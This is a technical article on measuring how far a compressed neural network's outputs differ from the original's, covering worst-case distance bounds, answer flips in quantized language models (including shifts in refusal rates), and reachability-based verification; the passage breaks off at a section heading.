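# Measuring how far a compressed neural network's outputs differ from the original's

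## Compressed networks and how to measure their distance from the original

Neural network compression replaces a trained network with one that does the same job but is smaller or needs less computation. Engineers usually judge the replacement by its test accuracy and accept it if accuracy has barely changed. Researchers in formal verification, the field that proves mathematically how programs and networks behave, compare the two networks directly. They measure how far apart the outputs are when both networks receive the same input, and look for the largest gap anywhere in a region of inputs. Here f denotes the original network and g the compressed one.

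A typical microcontroller, the single-chip computer inside a sensor or an appliance, has a few hundred kilobytes of memory, a clock of 40 to 400 MHz and a power budget of milliwatts, according to *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers* (Abushahla, Varam and colleagues, 2025). Numbers stored as 8-bit integers take a quarter of the memory of the usual 32-bit floating-point values, and multiplying and adding them uses about a twentieth of the energy. A controller that makes 100 decisions a second also has only ten milliseconds for each, and it shares the chip with other software. In *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025), a drone's network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons fits into 50 kB of memory and needs 93.4 microseconds per decision. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) describe controllers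 for a cart-mounted pole and a quadrotor that occupy 0.5 to 7.5 kB. They trained these networks small from the start, and they point out that compressing a finished network voids any statistical guarantee established for it. A bound on the distance between the original network f and the compressed network g can restore part of that guarantee. If f's output always stays at least 0.5 from a danger threshold, and g's output never differs from f's by more than 0.2, then g's output stays at least 0.3 from the threshold.

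### ReLU networks and three ways to shrink them

A feedforward network passes its input through layers in one direction. Each neuron multiplies the values from the layer before by its weights, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. The activation function in most of this literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer usually leaves it out. Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, give an example small enough to work by hand, with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs:

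h₁ = max(0, −2x₁ + x₂ + 1),  h₂ = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ + 1)

y₁ = 2h₁ − h₂ + 2,  y₂ = −h₁ − 2h₂ + 2

The input (0, 1) gives h = (2, 3) and the output (3, −6). For the input (1, 0), the first sum is −1, so h₁ is 0, and the output is (0, −2). As long as no sum changes sign, the outputs are linear functions of the inputs, so the network is a continuous piecewise linear function.

Pruning sets weights to zero or removes whole neurons. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) describes a common rule that removes the weights of smallest magnitude, on the assumption that they hardly affect the prediction. In the network above, zeroing the weight of 1 that leads from x₂ to the first neuron changes the output at (0, 1) from (3, −6) to (1, −5). Removing that neuron gives (−1, −4). At (1, 0) neither change affects the output, because the neuron was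 already at zero there.

Quantization stores weights, and sometimes the intermediate values, with fewer bits. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) describes the standard scheme. The quantizer divides a number by a scale s, rounds the result to the nearest integer, and clamps that integer to the range the bits allow. Multiplying by s then recovers an approximate value. With s = 0.1 and signed 8-bit integers, which run from −128 to 127, a weight of 1.94 becomes 19 and comes back as 1.9. A weight of 20 would need the integer 200, which is clamped to 127 and comes back as 12.7. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) uses a cruder version that rounds weights to whole numbers. Its example neuron max(0, 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂) becomes max(0, 2x₁ − 2x₂), and its output at the input (5, 3) changes from 3.2 to 4.

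The third route is knowledge distillation, which trains a smaller network g, the student, to imitate f, the teacher. Suppose the teacher computes max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1) and the student has a single neuron, w·max(0, x). At x = 1 and x = 2, the teacher's outputs are 1 and 3. The least-squares fit is w = 1.4, so the student returns 1.4 and 2.8 instead. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), agreement between real students and their teachers also stayed below 100 percent on every dataset.

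### What each measure averages or maximizes over

Test accuracy is the share of labeled test inputs on which a network's answer matches the label. Compression methods optimize for it, or for something close to it. Abushahla and colleagues write quantization as minimizing the average loss on a test set under a storage limit, and Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, write pruning as maximizing accuracy on a dataset within a budget. Neither formula includes the outputs of the original network f. *Deep Microcompression* (2026) is typical in reporting a 55.8-fold compression of the weights of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, with an accuracy of 98.77 percent. That accuracy measures how often the compressed network g is right on the test images, but neither figure shows where g differs from f. The two networks can also have equal accuracy despite flips, which are inputs on which compression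 turns a right answer wrong or a wrong one right.

The mean output difference compares the two networks by averaging ‖f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)‖ over N sample inputs, and it needs no labels. In *Compression Repair for Feedforward Neural Networks Based on Model Equivalence Evaluation*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe it as a natural loss for retraining a compressed network, but they count the repair as finished only when the largest difference over a whole input set meets a chosen limit. A similar measure for classifiers is average top-1 agreement, the share of inputs on which f and g pick the same label. Two networks that are both usually right will usually agree, whether or not one has learned from the other, so *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) includes a control, a second student trained from an independent teacher.

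An average over samples can be tiny while the difference at some unsampled input is large. The worst-case output difference closes that gap:

D = sup over x in X of ‖f(x) − g(x)‖

The supremum is the smallest number that no difference exceeds. If both networks are continuous and X is closed and bounded, it is the largest difference. If g rounds its intermediate values, its outputs can jump, and the differences may come arbitrarily close to the supremum without reaching it. Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, use this quantity to state how precise a compression is. Cooke, Mo and Xiang (2023), in *Guaranteed Quantization Error Computation for Neural Network Model Compression*, computed it for a randomly generated network with one input, three hidden layers of 50 neurons and one output. Cutting every weight and bias to four decimal places changed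 each by less than 0.0001 and reduced the model from 35.0 to 19.6 KB. Over the inputs [0, 1], they found D = 0.5008, which they note is very small compared with the range of this network's outputs. D is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of f's outputs.

When a network has several outputs, D depends on the norm, the rule that turns a list of differences into one number. Eleftheriadis and colleagues compare the output (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) with (0.25, 0.6, 0.15). The L1 norm adds the absolute differences and gives 0.2, the Euclidean norm L2 gives about 0.12, and the L∞ norm takes the largest absolute difference, 0.1. D also depends on X. Debbas and colleagues take X to be a small box around one chosen input, so the resulting value of D does not apply to inputs outside that box. Cooke and colleagues use the full range of normalized inputs, which covers every legitimate input but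 is usually harder to analyze.

The networks f and g are ε-equivalent on X if ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in X, that is, if D ≤ ε (some papers require strict inequality). They are Top-1 equivalent on X if they give the highest score to the same class or action at every x in X. The two outputs just compared meet this condition, since both score the second class highest. Eleftheriadis and colleagues observe that Top-1 equivalence is transitive, while ε-equivalence need not be. If an engineer prunes f and then quantizes the result, keeping each step within ε, the final network is guaranteed only to be within 2ε of f.

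Both properties are hard to prove. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that deciding ε-equivalence of ReLU networks is coNP-complete for any p-norm, including L1, L2 and L∞. Teuber, Kern and colleagues proved the same for Top-1 equivalence in *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024). Anyone can quickly check a disagreement once it has been found, but nobody knows a general method that can prove in polynomial time that there are none.

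### Two networks that agree on every test point

Take a single input x between 0 and 1 and two classes, A and B. The first layer of f computes a = max(0, x − 0.45) and b = max(0, 0.45 − x), so that a + b is the distance of x from 0.45. The second layer passes a and b along and adds a third neuron, c = max(0, 3 − 100a − 100b). The final scores are

A: 0.65 − c,  B: x + c

where the network recovers x as a − b + 0.45. The neuron c is zero everywhere except between 0.42 and 0.48, where it climbs to a peak of 3 at x = 0.45 and falls again.

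The test set is the eleven points 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. The correct label is A for points up to 0.6 and B from 0.7 onward. The neuron c is zero at all eleven points, so an engineer who prunes neurons that never respond to the data would remove it. That leaves g with the scores 0.65 and x.

Both networks get 11 out of 11, the mean output difference on the test points is 0, and the top-1 agreement is 100 percent. At x = 0.45, however, f gives A a score of −2.35 and B a score of 3.45, and chooses B, while g gives 0.65 and 0.45 and chooses A. The two scores always differ by c in opposite directions, so over X = [0, 1] the value of D is 3 in L∞, about 4.24 in L2 and 6 in L1. In L∞ the networks are ε-equivalent only for an ε of 3 or more. They are not Top-1 equivalent, since f picks B from about 0.421 to 0.479 and g picks A there. Averaging over the whole interval instead of the eleven points gives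 a mean difference of 0.09 in L∞, the area of a triangle 0.06 wide and 3 high. Other choices of X give other verdicts on the same two networks:

| Input set X | D in L∞ | D in L1 | Top-1 equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eleven test points | 0 | 0 | yes |
| [0.5, 1] | 0 | 0 | yes |
| [0, 0.421] | 0.1 | 0.2 | yes |
| [0, 0.43] | 1 | 2 | no |
| [0, 1] | 3 | 6 | no |

The bad interval is narrow, and the L∞ difference stays within 0.5 on the other 95 percent of [0, 1]. Li and colleagues prefer to certify the share of inputs that stay within the bound, because a worst-case test fails on a single bad input, however rare. But how often inputs fall in the bad interval depends on how they arrive. A sensor reading that drifts slowly from 0.3 to 0.6, for example, will pass through it every time.

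### Reachable sets, upper bounds and lower bounds

In the example, we can read D off the formula. For a network with hundreds of neurons, verification tools often work with sets instead of single inputs. The reachable set f(X) is the set of all outputs that f can produce from inputs in X. Computing it exactly takes a lot of computation, so many tools compute an over-approximation instead, which *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) defines as any set that contains f(X), possibly along with other values. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) explain in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that if this larger set lies inside the permitted region, the true outputs do too, which proves the property. If part of the larger set lies outside the region, that part may contain only extra values, so the property may still hold.

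A tool that treats f and g separately can greatly overestimate their difference. Paulsen and colleagues take f(x) = 2.1x and g(x) = 2x for x between −1 and 1. The outputs of f fill [−2.1, 2.1] and those of g fill [−2, 2]. Subtracting one interval from the other gives [−4.1, 4.1], but the true difference, 0.1x, stays within [−0.1, 0.1]. The subtraction gives a wider range because it pairs f's output at one input with g's output at another. Xiang and Shao's first formula for the distance is loose for the same reason, since its supremum runs over the two output sets independently. The quantity they then compute uses the same input for both networks.

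An over-approximation gives an upper bound on D, a proven ε that the difference between f and g cannot exceed for any input in X. Testing a specific input gives a lower bound. If f and g differ by 1 at some x, then D is at least 1. Testing more inputs can raise the lower bound but never gives an upper bound. For the pair with the hidden neuron, the B scores of f fill [0, 3.45] and those of g fill [0, 1], so subtracting the intervals proves that the B scores differ by at most 3.45. The bound for the A scores is 3, so D in L∞ is at most 3.45. Trying x = 0.43 shows that D is at least 1. These bounds prove that the difference stays within a tolerance of 4 and that it exceeds a tolerance of 0.5 for at least one input. A tolerance of 2 lies between the bounds, so they don't show whether the difference ever exceeds it. Paulsen and colleagues' tool labels these three outcomes verified, falsified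 and unknown. Before returning unknown, it splits the input region into smaller pieces and tries again.

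## What an unchanged accuracy score can hide

Compression changes a model's accuracy by the share of answers that turn from wrong to right, minus the share that turn from right to wrong. If 5 percent of the answers go each way, accuracy stays the same although 10 percent of the answers have flipped. With F for the share of flips and Δ for the change in accuracy, the two directions are

wrong to right: (F + Δ)/2,  right to wrong: (F − Δ)/2

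so anyone who knows F and Δ can work out both. Accuracy alone only puts a ceiling on F. If f and g are each right on a share a of the test set, each is wrong on 1 − a. Every flip is an error that one of them makes and the other doesn't, so F is at most 2(1 − a). Two versions of LeNet-5 that both reach 98.77 percent can therefore differ by no more than 2.46 percent flips. Two models that both score 50 percent can flip on every question.

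### What a million test points can miss

Comparing answers one by one reveals flips, but not a fault that lies between the test points. Suppose a controller has five inputs, and g goes wrong only inside a box that covers 1 percent of each input's range. The box fills 0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ of the input space, so a million points drawn uniformly have a 99.99 percent chance of missing it. A 95 percent chance of at least one hit takes about 30 billion points, or 32 days of computing at 93.4 microseconds per decision, the speed of the drone network described earlier. With ten inputs, the box would fill 10⁻²⁰ of the space, and no practical amount of uniform sampling would be likely to hit it.

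Real test sets cluster where people collected data instead of covering the input space uniformly. They are more likely than uniform random points to hit the faulty box if it lies in one of those clusters, and less likely if it doesn't. An algorithm that searches for inputs where the two networks disagree can be much better at finding them than random sampling.

### Flips in compressed language models

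Most of the evidence on flips comes from large language models. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 2 and Yi chat models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. Their main comparison tested six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within 2 percent of the 16-bit original, while flips reached 13.6 percent. Only the scheme that stored weights in 8 bits and left intermediate values at 16 produced almost no flips. Harder tasks had more flips. One 4-bit scheme flipped 8 to 16 percent of the answers on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and 3 to 6 percent on PIQA, an easier test of physical common sense. These figures exclude changes from one wrong answer to another, which would raise the MMLU figures by another 43 percent.

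Pruning had the same effect. When Dutta and colleagues removed the last layers of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, flips increased almost linearly with the number of layers removed, starting before accuracy changed.

Gains and losses balance surprisingly well, given that a four-option question has three wrong options and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the top margin, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. For the largest Llama 2 on MMLU, the margin averaged 0.758 when the answer was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Small errors therefore change wrong answers more easily, and 4-bit quantization changed 13.2 percent of the wrong answers and 5.0 percent of the right ones. Suppose a model with these rates starts with 600 right answers out of 1,000. It loses 30 of them and changes 53 of the wrong ones. If a third of those 53 become right,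 as they would by chance, it gains 18. The actual share is usually above a third because the remaining options are not equally likely, and this brings the gains close to the losses.

Perplexity, the other common score for compressed language models, can hide changes in the same way. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the actual next token. If quantization raises some of these log-probabilities and lowers others by the same total amount, perplexity stays the same.

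Dutta and colleagues tested whether the flips matter for uses other than exams. They ran the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that call for free text, and had GPT-4 score the replies out of ten. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell from 7.43 to between 6.80 and 7.23, depending on the compression scheme. The 13-billion version rose by about 0.3 under two schemes, which they attribute to noise in GPT-4's scoring. Noise of that size makes any single comparison doubtful, but it is less likely to explain why all eleven compressed copies of the two largest models scored below their originals. The team also read some of the replies, an assessment they describe as subjective. When asked to list only books published after 1980, the 4-bit Llama included titles from 1954.

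Later work has found the same pattern with other models and tasks. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, compared base models with copies quantized to between 8 and 2 bits, and usually found a shift in behavior even where accuracy and perplexity had held. Vallecillos-Ruiz, d'Aloisio and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs*, gave six models and their quantized copies buggy Java programs to repair. A copy could repair about as many bugs as its original, but largely different ones. Their measure divides the number of bugs that both models repaired by the number that at least one repaired, then corrects for a difference in how many each repaired. If the original and the copy each repair 50 bugs and share 30, the score is 30/70, or 0.43. If the copy repairs 30 bugs, all of which the original also repairs, the corrected score is 1, because the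 copy has lost ability without shifting to other bugs. A bug counted as repaired if any of ten attempts passed the tests. If a model draws those attempts at random, two runs of the same model would also differ somewhat.

### From divergence to changed tokens

Flips depend only on the final answer. A finer comparison uses the whole probability distribution. If f gives token v the probability p(v) and g gives it q(v), the two usual distances are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the total variation:

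KL = Σ p(v) · log(p(v)/q(v)),  TV = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

KL divergence and total variation (TV) are both zero when the distributions are the same. Total variation is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. On a single token, you can't tell from either distance whether the top choice has changed. If f gives two options probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and g gives them 0.49 and 0.51, the top choice changes even though TV is 0.02 and KL is 0.0008. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 under f and 0.75 and 0.25 under g, TV rises to 0.20 and KL to 0.14, but the top choice stays the same.

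Averaged over many tokens, larger distances go with more changes. Dutta and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.981 between KL divergence and flips on MMLU. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) examines how many changes a given distance corresponds to, using 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 open models. Nine methods produced the copies, including rounding, several kinds of pruning, layer removal and random noise. Each copy was given the same text as its original, token by token, so an early difference could not make the later text differ. Felicio counts a change whenever the most likely next token differs, whether or not either token is right, which is broader than counting flips between right and wrong answers.

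The share of changed tokens divided by the average total variation (TV) had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95 percent of the copies. An average TV of 0.08 therefore means that roughly 8 tokens in 100 change. KL divergence doesn't convert so directly into a share of changed tokens. When compression shifts the model's scores by a small amount, the gap between the two leading tokens changes in proportion to the shift, and so does the number of changed tokens. KL is at its minimum when f and g agree, so it grows with the square of the shift, and the number of changed tokens grows with the square root of KL.

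This square root is also why the relation varies with the text. The number of changes should follow the average of the tokens' roots, but reports average KL over all tokens first, so a reader can only take the root of that average. If each of a text's 100 tokens has a KL of 0.01, the average root is 0.1. If one token in a second text has a KL of 1 and the other 99 have none, the average KL is again 0.01, but the average root is only 0.01, so the first text should contain about ten times as many changes. Ordinary prose is closer to the first text, while worked solutions to math problems resemble the second, since most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence. Across models and texts, the number of changes per unit of √KL varied fourfold.

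KL ranks copies of the same model well when they are measured on the same text. Felicio compared pairs of copies whose rates of change differed by at least 10 percent, and KL ranked only 0.2 percent of them in the wrong order. For pairs measured on different models and texts, KL got the order wrong 10.8 percent of the time and total variation 1.3 percent.

The ratio has usually been near one in experiments, but in a later test on three new models it fell to 0.91 for one of them on computer code. Felicio proves a weaker claim, that the top token can change only where total variation is at least half the gap between the two highest probabilities.

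### Near-ties and improvements

Many of these changes are arguably harmless. Flips concentrate on questions where f was nearly undecided, and nobody had much reason to rely on those answers. The same 8-bit copy can also answer a question differently from one run to the next. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) reports that, in six small models, rearranging the questions that an 8-bit copy processed together changed between 57 and 119 percent as many answers as the quantization itself had.

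If flips mostly mark near-ties, a disagreement between two copies should add little to what the model's own probabilities already show. *One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) tested this on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. An 8-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, answered the questions, and a copy with fewer bits answered the same questions for comparison. The 6-bit copy was as accurate as the 8-bit one (49.8 against 49.5 percent) but chose a different option on 15.8 percent of the questions. For the larger Qwen3-1.7B, the two copies disagreed on 9.8 percent of the questions, again at equal accuracy.

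One measure of how well the disagreement picks out wrong answers is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is guessing. The best disagreement score reached 0.684. The entropy of the 8-bit copy's probabilities, which measures how spread out they are, reached 0.682, a difference well within the margin of error. Running the 8-bit copy again with the options in a different order did better, at 0.732.

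These results support the near-tie account for mild quantization, but the account fails when compression does more damage. The 3-bit copy of the small model was close to guessing, and it disagreed most with the answers the 8-bit copy was most confident in. Pruning can also overturn a clear decision, as in the earlier hidden-neuron example, where f scored B 5.8 points above A. Even when two answers have nearly equal scores, the difference between them can matter a lot to the person who receives the answer.

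The other reply is that some flips are improvements. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate the number of flips from the share that are gains. If V out of N answers flip and a share u of the flips are gains, the score changes by V(2u − 1)/N. They compared 28 quantized copies of one model and 41 of another on tasks that included coding, mathematics and following instructions. Across each full set, copies with a higher KL divergence scored worse (rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86). Among the copies closest to their originals, 17 of one model and 16 of the other, the correlations with the score were 0.00 and a non-significant −0.24. KL still tracked the number of flips in these copies, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.55, but it didn't reliably show whether the flips were gains or losses. On coding problems that exactly one of two copies solved,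 the copy with the lower KL was the successful one 42 to 49 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance.

Two compressed copies can be equally far from the original model but differ widely in accuracy. Felicio reports two ways of pruning a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model that led to the same KL divergence on math problems and changed nearly the same share of tokens. One lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, and the other raised it by 4.8.

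Neither flip rate nor accuracy can therefore replace the other. Dutta and colleagues concede that accuracy may be enough for someone who only wants a high score on a task that closely resembles the benchmark. They call flips a warning that behavior has changed, whether or not the results get worse. If someone tested the original network thoroughly and wants to rely on those tests for the compressed one, even an improved answer is one the tests did not cover.

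### Rare groups and unfamiliar inputs

Gains and losses can also fall on different kinds of input. If a group makes up 1 percent of the test set and accuracy on it drops from 90 to 50 percent, overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, which a small gain elsewhere can offset. The first evidence came from studies of pruned image classifiers, two of which *Compress and Compare* (Boggust, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2024) summarizes. Hooker and colleagues found that pruning had a negligible effect on overall accuracy but disproportionately harmed performance on rare subgroups. Liebenwein and colleagues found that pruned image models often did poorly on inputs that differed from the training data. *Compress and Compare* also reports a case from interviews with practitioners, in which an object detector began to produce jittery outputs after quantization. The developers noticed only when they ran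 it on the device for a demonstration.

*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) is the largest subgroup study of language models. It compares the answers of ten models with those of five quantized copies of each, on 13 datasets about social bias. On some datasets the overall bias score did not change significantly, yet 13 to 21 percent of the answers switched between biased and unbiased. The 21 percent comes from a dataset of free-text replies labeled by an automatic classifier. That classifier overcounts changes on some datasets of this kind, so its figures there are upper limits. Answers changed 10 to 20 percent of the time when the original model was very uncertain, but less than 2 percent on most datasets when it was confident.

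On average across all models, biased answers about short people fell by 1.1 percent and those about men rose by 1.6 percent. In the compressed copies of one model, Qwen 2.5 14B, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3 percent and those about men rose by 7 percent. Hua and colleagues found no consistent direction across model families, and larger models were no more stable than small ones. The number of bits mattered more, as simple 8-bit rounding significantly changed about 2 percent of the overall bias measures, while the 4-bit methods changed 9 to 13 percent.

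### Refusals and harmful answers

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but ordinary benchmarks don't test whether they still do so after compression. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and format for six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, refusals fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the usual quality scores, which measure how closely the output resembles a reference text, held or improved. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods that use sample data when rounding the weights. In the two worst cases, both copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama, the main quality score rose by more than 8 points. Rounding is unlikely to have made the model that much better, so the score probably reflects something other than ability.

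In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B lost 1.7 percent on a test of clinical knowledge, the smallest loss of any model in the paper. But the share of harmful medical requests it refused fell from 37.3 to 30.7 percent. The choice of model affected refusal rates more than the number of bits did, since the five original models refused between 10.2 and 74.9 percent of the requests.

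Other comparisons found little change. In Kadadekar's own data, the refusal rates of copies with 4 to 8 bits in GGUF, a file format common on personal computers, differed from the original's by less than 3 points, as judged by a language model. Abbas and colleagues cite two similar results. Hong and colleagues (2024) found moderate quantization largely benign across eight aspects of trustworthiness, and Prasad and Pal (2026) found standard 4-bit quantization close to neutral for the safety of most models. In Prasad and Pal's study, the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, had larger effects than quantization.

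A stable refusal rate can hide flips just as a stable accuracy can. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) covers models whose weights are unchanged but whose stored intermediate results for earlier tokens are compressed to fewer bits. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B refused 107 of 320 harmful requests (33.4 percent), down from 114 (35.6 percent). But the compressed version answered about 23 (20.2 percent) of the requests that the original had refused, so it must have newly refused about 16 others. For Gemma-2-9B, the same compression flipped only 0.4 percent of the earlier refusals. At 2 bits, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 72.8 to 13.4 percent, a change that is obvious from the rate alone.

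Abbas and colleagues measured both quantities in eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. These are their 4-bit results for four of the models, on 520 harmful requests and on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions:

| Model | Harmful requests not refused (change in points) | Requests with a changed outcome | TruthfulQA accuracy (change in points) | TruthfulQA flips |
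|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +0.4 | 0.8% | −1.0 | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −1.0 | 5.2% | −1.1 | 7.7% |
| Gemma-3-1B | +6.2 | 17.7% | −1.2 | 8.1% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | +18.5 | 28.1% | −0.6 | 5.5% |

None of the changes in TruthfulQA accuracy is statistically significant. SmolLM2-1.7B lost the least accuracy on that test but had by far the largest fall in refusals. By the formula at the start of this section, it stopped refusing 23.3 percent of the harmful requests and began refusing another 4.8 percent.

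The measured size of such effects depends on the method. A common method searches each reply for typical phrases of refusal. In a sample that deliberately included known failures of this method, it found only a third of the refusals that human annotators had marked. One model family, for instance, used a curly apostrophe that was missing from the list of phrases. With a corrected list, the measured refusal rate fell by an average of 4.7 points across the eight models after 4-bit quantization. When calibrated against the human labels, the rise in replies that actually helped with a harmful request was 2.6 points. The choice of method can matter even more on multiple-choice tests. On a test of telling correct answers from hallucinated ones, the 4-bit SmolLM2-1.7B gained 9.8 points or lost 13.6, depending on whether Abbas and colleagues scored the text of each option or the letter in front of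 it.

Part of the disagreement between studies also seems to come from the rounding itself. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, registered the main tests in advance and ran them on three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. At 4 bits, one model gave harmful replies more often in one of the tests, another less often in a different test, and the third showed no significant shift. The 8-bit copies, which served as a check on noise, changed the verdict on 3 to 10 percent of individual requests without changing the overall rate.

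In the two models whose behavior had shifted, Kaya then replaced the real rounding errors with shuffled or random errors of the same size. These moved single copies up or down by a few points but had almost no effect on average. Scaling the real errors changed behavior nearly in proportion, and reversing their sign reversed the estimated shift. A different 4-bit format shifted neither model. Neither the number of bits nor the probability that a copy gave to harmless text predicted how refusals would change, so Kaya concludes that each compressed copy has to be compared with its own original.

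## Joining the two networks and computing the set of output differences

Most verification tools take a single network and compute the outputs it can produce from a set of inputs. To use such a tool on a pair, Xiang and Shao join f and g into one network that takes an input x and returns f(x) − g(x). D is the size of the largest output that the joined network can produce from X.

### Building the joined network

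Take a network f with two hidden layers and a smaller network g with one:

f: a₁ = max(0, x), a₂ = max(0, x − 1), b = max(0, a₁ − 0.5a₂), f(x) = b

g: c = max(0, x), g(x) = 0.8c

Over the inputs X = [0, 2], f has a slope of 1 up to x = 1 and a slope of 0.5 after that. The network g replaces this bent line with a straight one of slope 0.8.

The first layer of the joined network stacks the first layers of f and g on top of each other, so both receive the same x. In later hidden layers, the weights of f and g form two blocks on the diagonal of a larger matrix, with zeros everywhere else. The zeros keep the values of one network out of the sums of the other. If g has fewer layers than f, extra layers with identity weights, no bias and no activation function carry its values forward unchanged until f has caught up. The two output layers then run side by side, and a final layer with the weights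 [I, −I], where I is the identity matrix, subtracts g's output from f's. For the pair above, with semicolons between the rows of each matrix, this gives:

| Layer | Weights | Biases | Values after the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stacked | [1; 1; 1] | [0; −1; 0] | a₁, a₂, c |
| 2, g padded | [1 −0.5 0; 0 0 1] | [0; 0] | b, c |
| 3, both output layers | [1 0; 0 0.8] | [0; 0] | f(x), g(x) |
| 4, subtraction | [1 −1] | 0 | f(x) − g(x) |

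For x = 2, the values after the four layers are (2, 1, 2), (1.5, 2), (1.5, 1.6) and −0.1.

Xiang and Shao prove that the joined network's output equals f(x) − g(x) for every input, so joining adds no error. The two networks can have different widths and depths, as long as they have the same number of inputs and the same number of outputs. A variant for control loops lets f and g receive different inputs.

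Joining makes the network larger. Two hidden layers of 50 neurons become one of 100, and a weight matrix between two such 100-neuron layers has 10,000 entries, half of them zeros. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* avoids the large matrices and the padding. Its algorithm sends the input set through f, records which part of the input set led to each piece of the result, and then sends those parts through g.

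### Exact sets from polyhedra and stars

A reachability tool sends the set X through the joined network layer by layer. The weights and biases turn a polyhedron, a region with flat faces, into another polyhedron. A ReLU neuron can bend the polyhedron if the neuron's sum is positive in one part and negative in another, so an exact tool cuts it where the sum is zero and continues with the two pieces. The joined network is linear within each final piece, so the tool can compute its outputs exactly.

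A star set describes a region by a center, a list of directions called generators, and linear constraints on how far a point may move along each of them. For the example, x = 1 + α with α between −1 and 1. Only a₂ changes sign, and its sum is α, so the tool cuts at α = 0:

α ≤ 0: f(x) − g(x) = (1 + α) − 0.8(1 + α) = 0.2 + 0.2α, which runs from 0 to 0.2

α ≥ 0: f(x) − g(x) = (1 + 0.5α) − 0.8(1 + α) = 0.2 − 0.3α, which runs from 0.2 down to −0.1

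The set of differences is [−0.1, 0.2]. Its largest absolute value is 0.2, at x = 1, and here ε equals D.

When the networks have several outputs, the largest norm in a polyhedron is always at one of its corners, so a tool can compute the norm at every corner of every piece and keep the maximum. Suppose one piece is a triangle with corners at (0.1, 0), (0.3, −0.4) and (0, 0.2). The second corner has the largest norm, which is 0.5 in L2, 0.4 in L∞ and 0.7 in L1.

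Xiang and Shao used NNV, a reachability tool that works with several kinds of sets. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) explain in *NNV* why stars take less computation than ordinary polyhedra. Polyhedron algorithms repeatedly convert between a list of faces and a list of corners, which is slow. With a star, a linear layer only changes the center and the generators, and a cut adds one constraint.

They compared the methods on the ACAS Xu networks, a family of 45 networks that give collision-avoidance advice to aircraft and have 300 hidden neurons each. They checked one safety property of each network separately, without joining networks. Exact stars settled all 45 cases in 1,371 seconds and found that the property held for 42 networks. Approximate stars, which enclose the result of a ReLU in one larger set instead of cutting the set, took 52 seconds but proved the property for only 29 of those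 42. Zonotopes, which are stars whose coefficients each have a fixed range and no other constraints, took 3 seconds and proved it for 2. The polyhedron method ran out of time on most of the networks.

Cutting makes exact methods slow. If n neurons change sign within X, there can be up to 2ⁿ pieces, although the actual number is usually far smaller. A joined network has the neurons of both f and g, and quantization adds to the problem because each neuron of g is a near-copy of one in f. If a neuron in f changes sign at x = 1 and its rounded copy at x = 1.0001, the tool cuts at both points and has to track the sliver between them. *Geometric Path Enumeration* reports that such slivers can also cause numerical errors in the software that checks whether a piece is empty. The first, exact version of its method took 54,390 seconds, about 15 hours, for nine pairs of networks.

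Larger networks require approximation. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) compares a network of 4,205,571 parameters, which models a dynamical system, with a replacement of 66,947 parameters. It uses certified linear approximations with known error limits instead of computing exact sets.

### Intervals and smaller boxes

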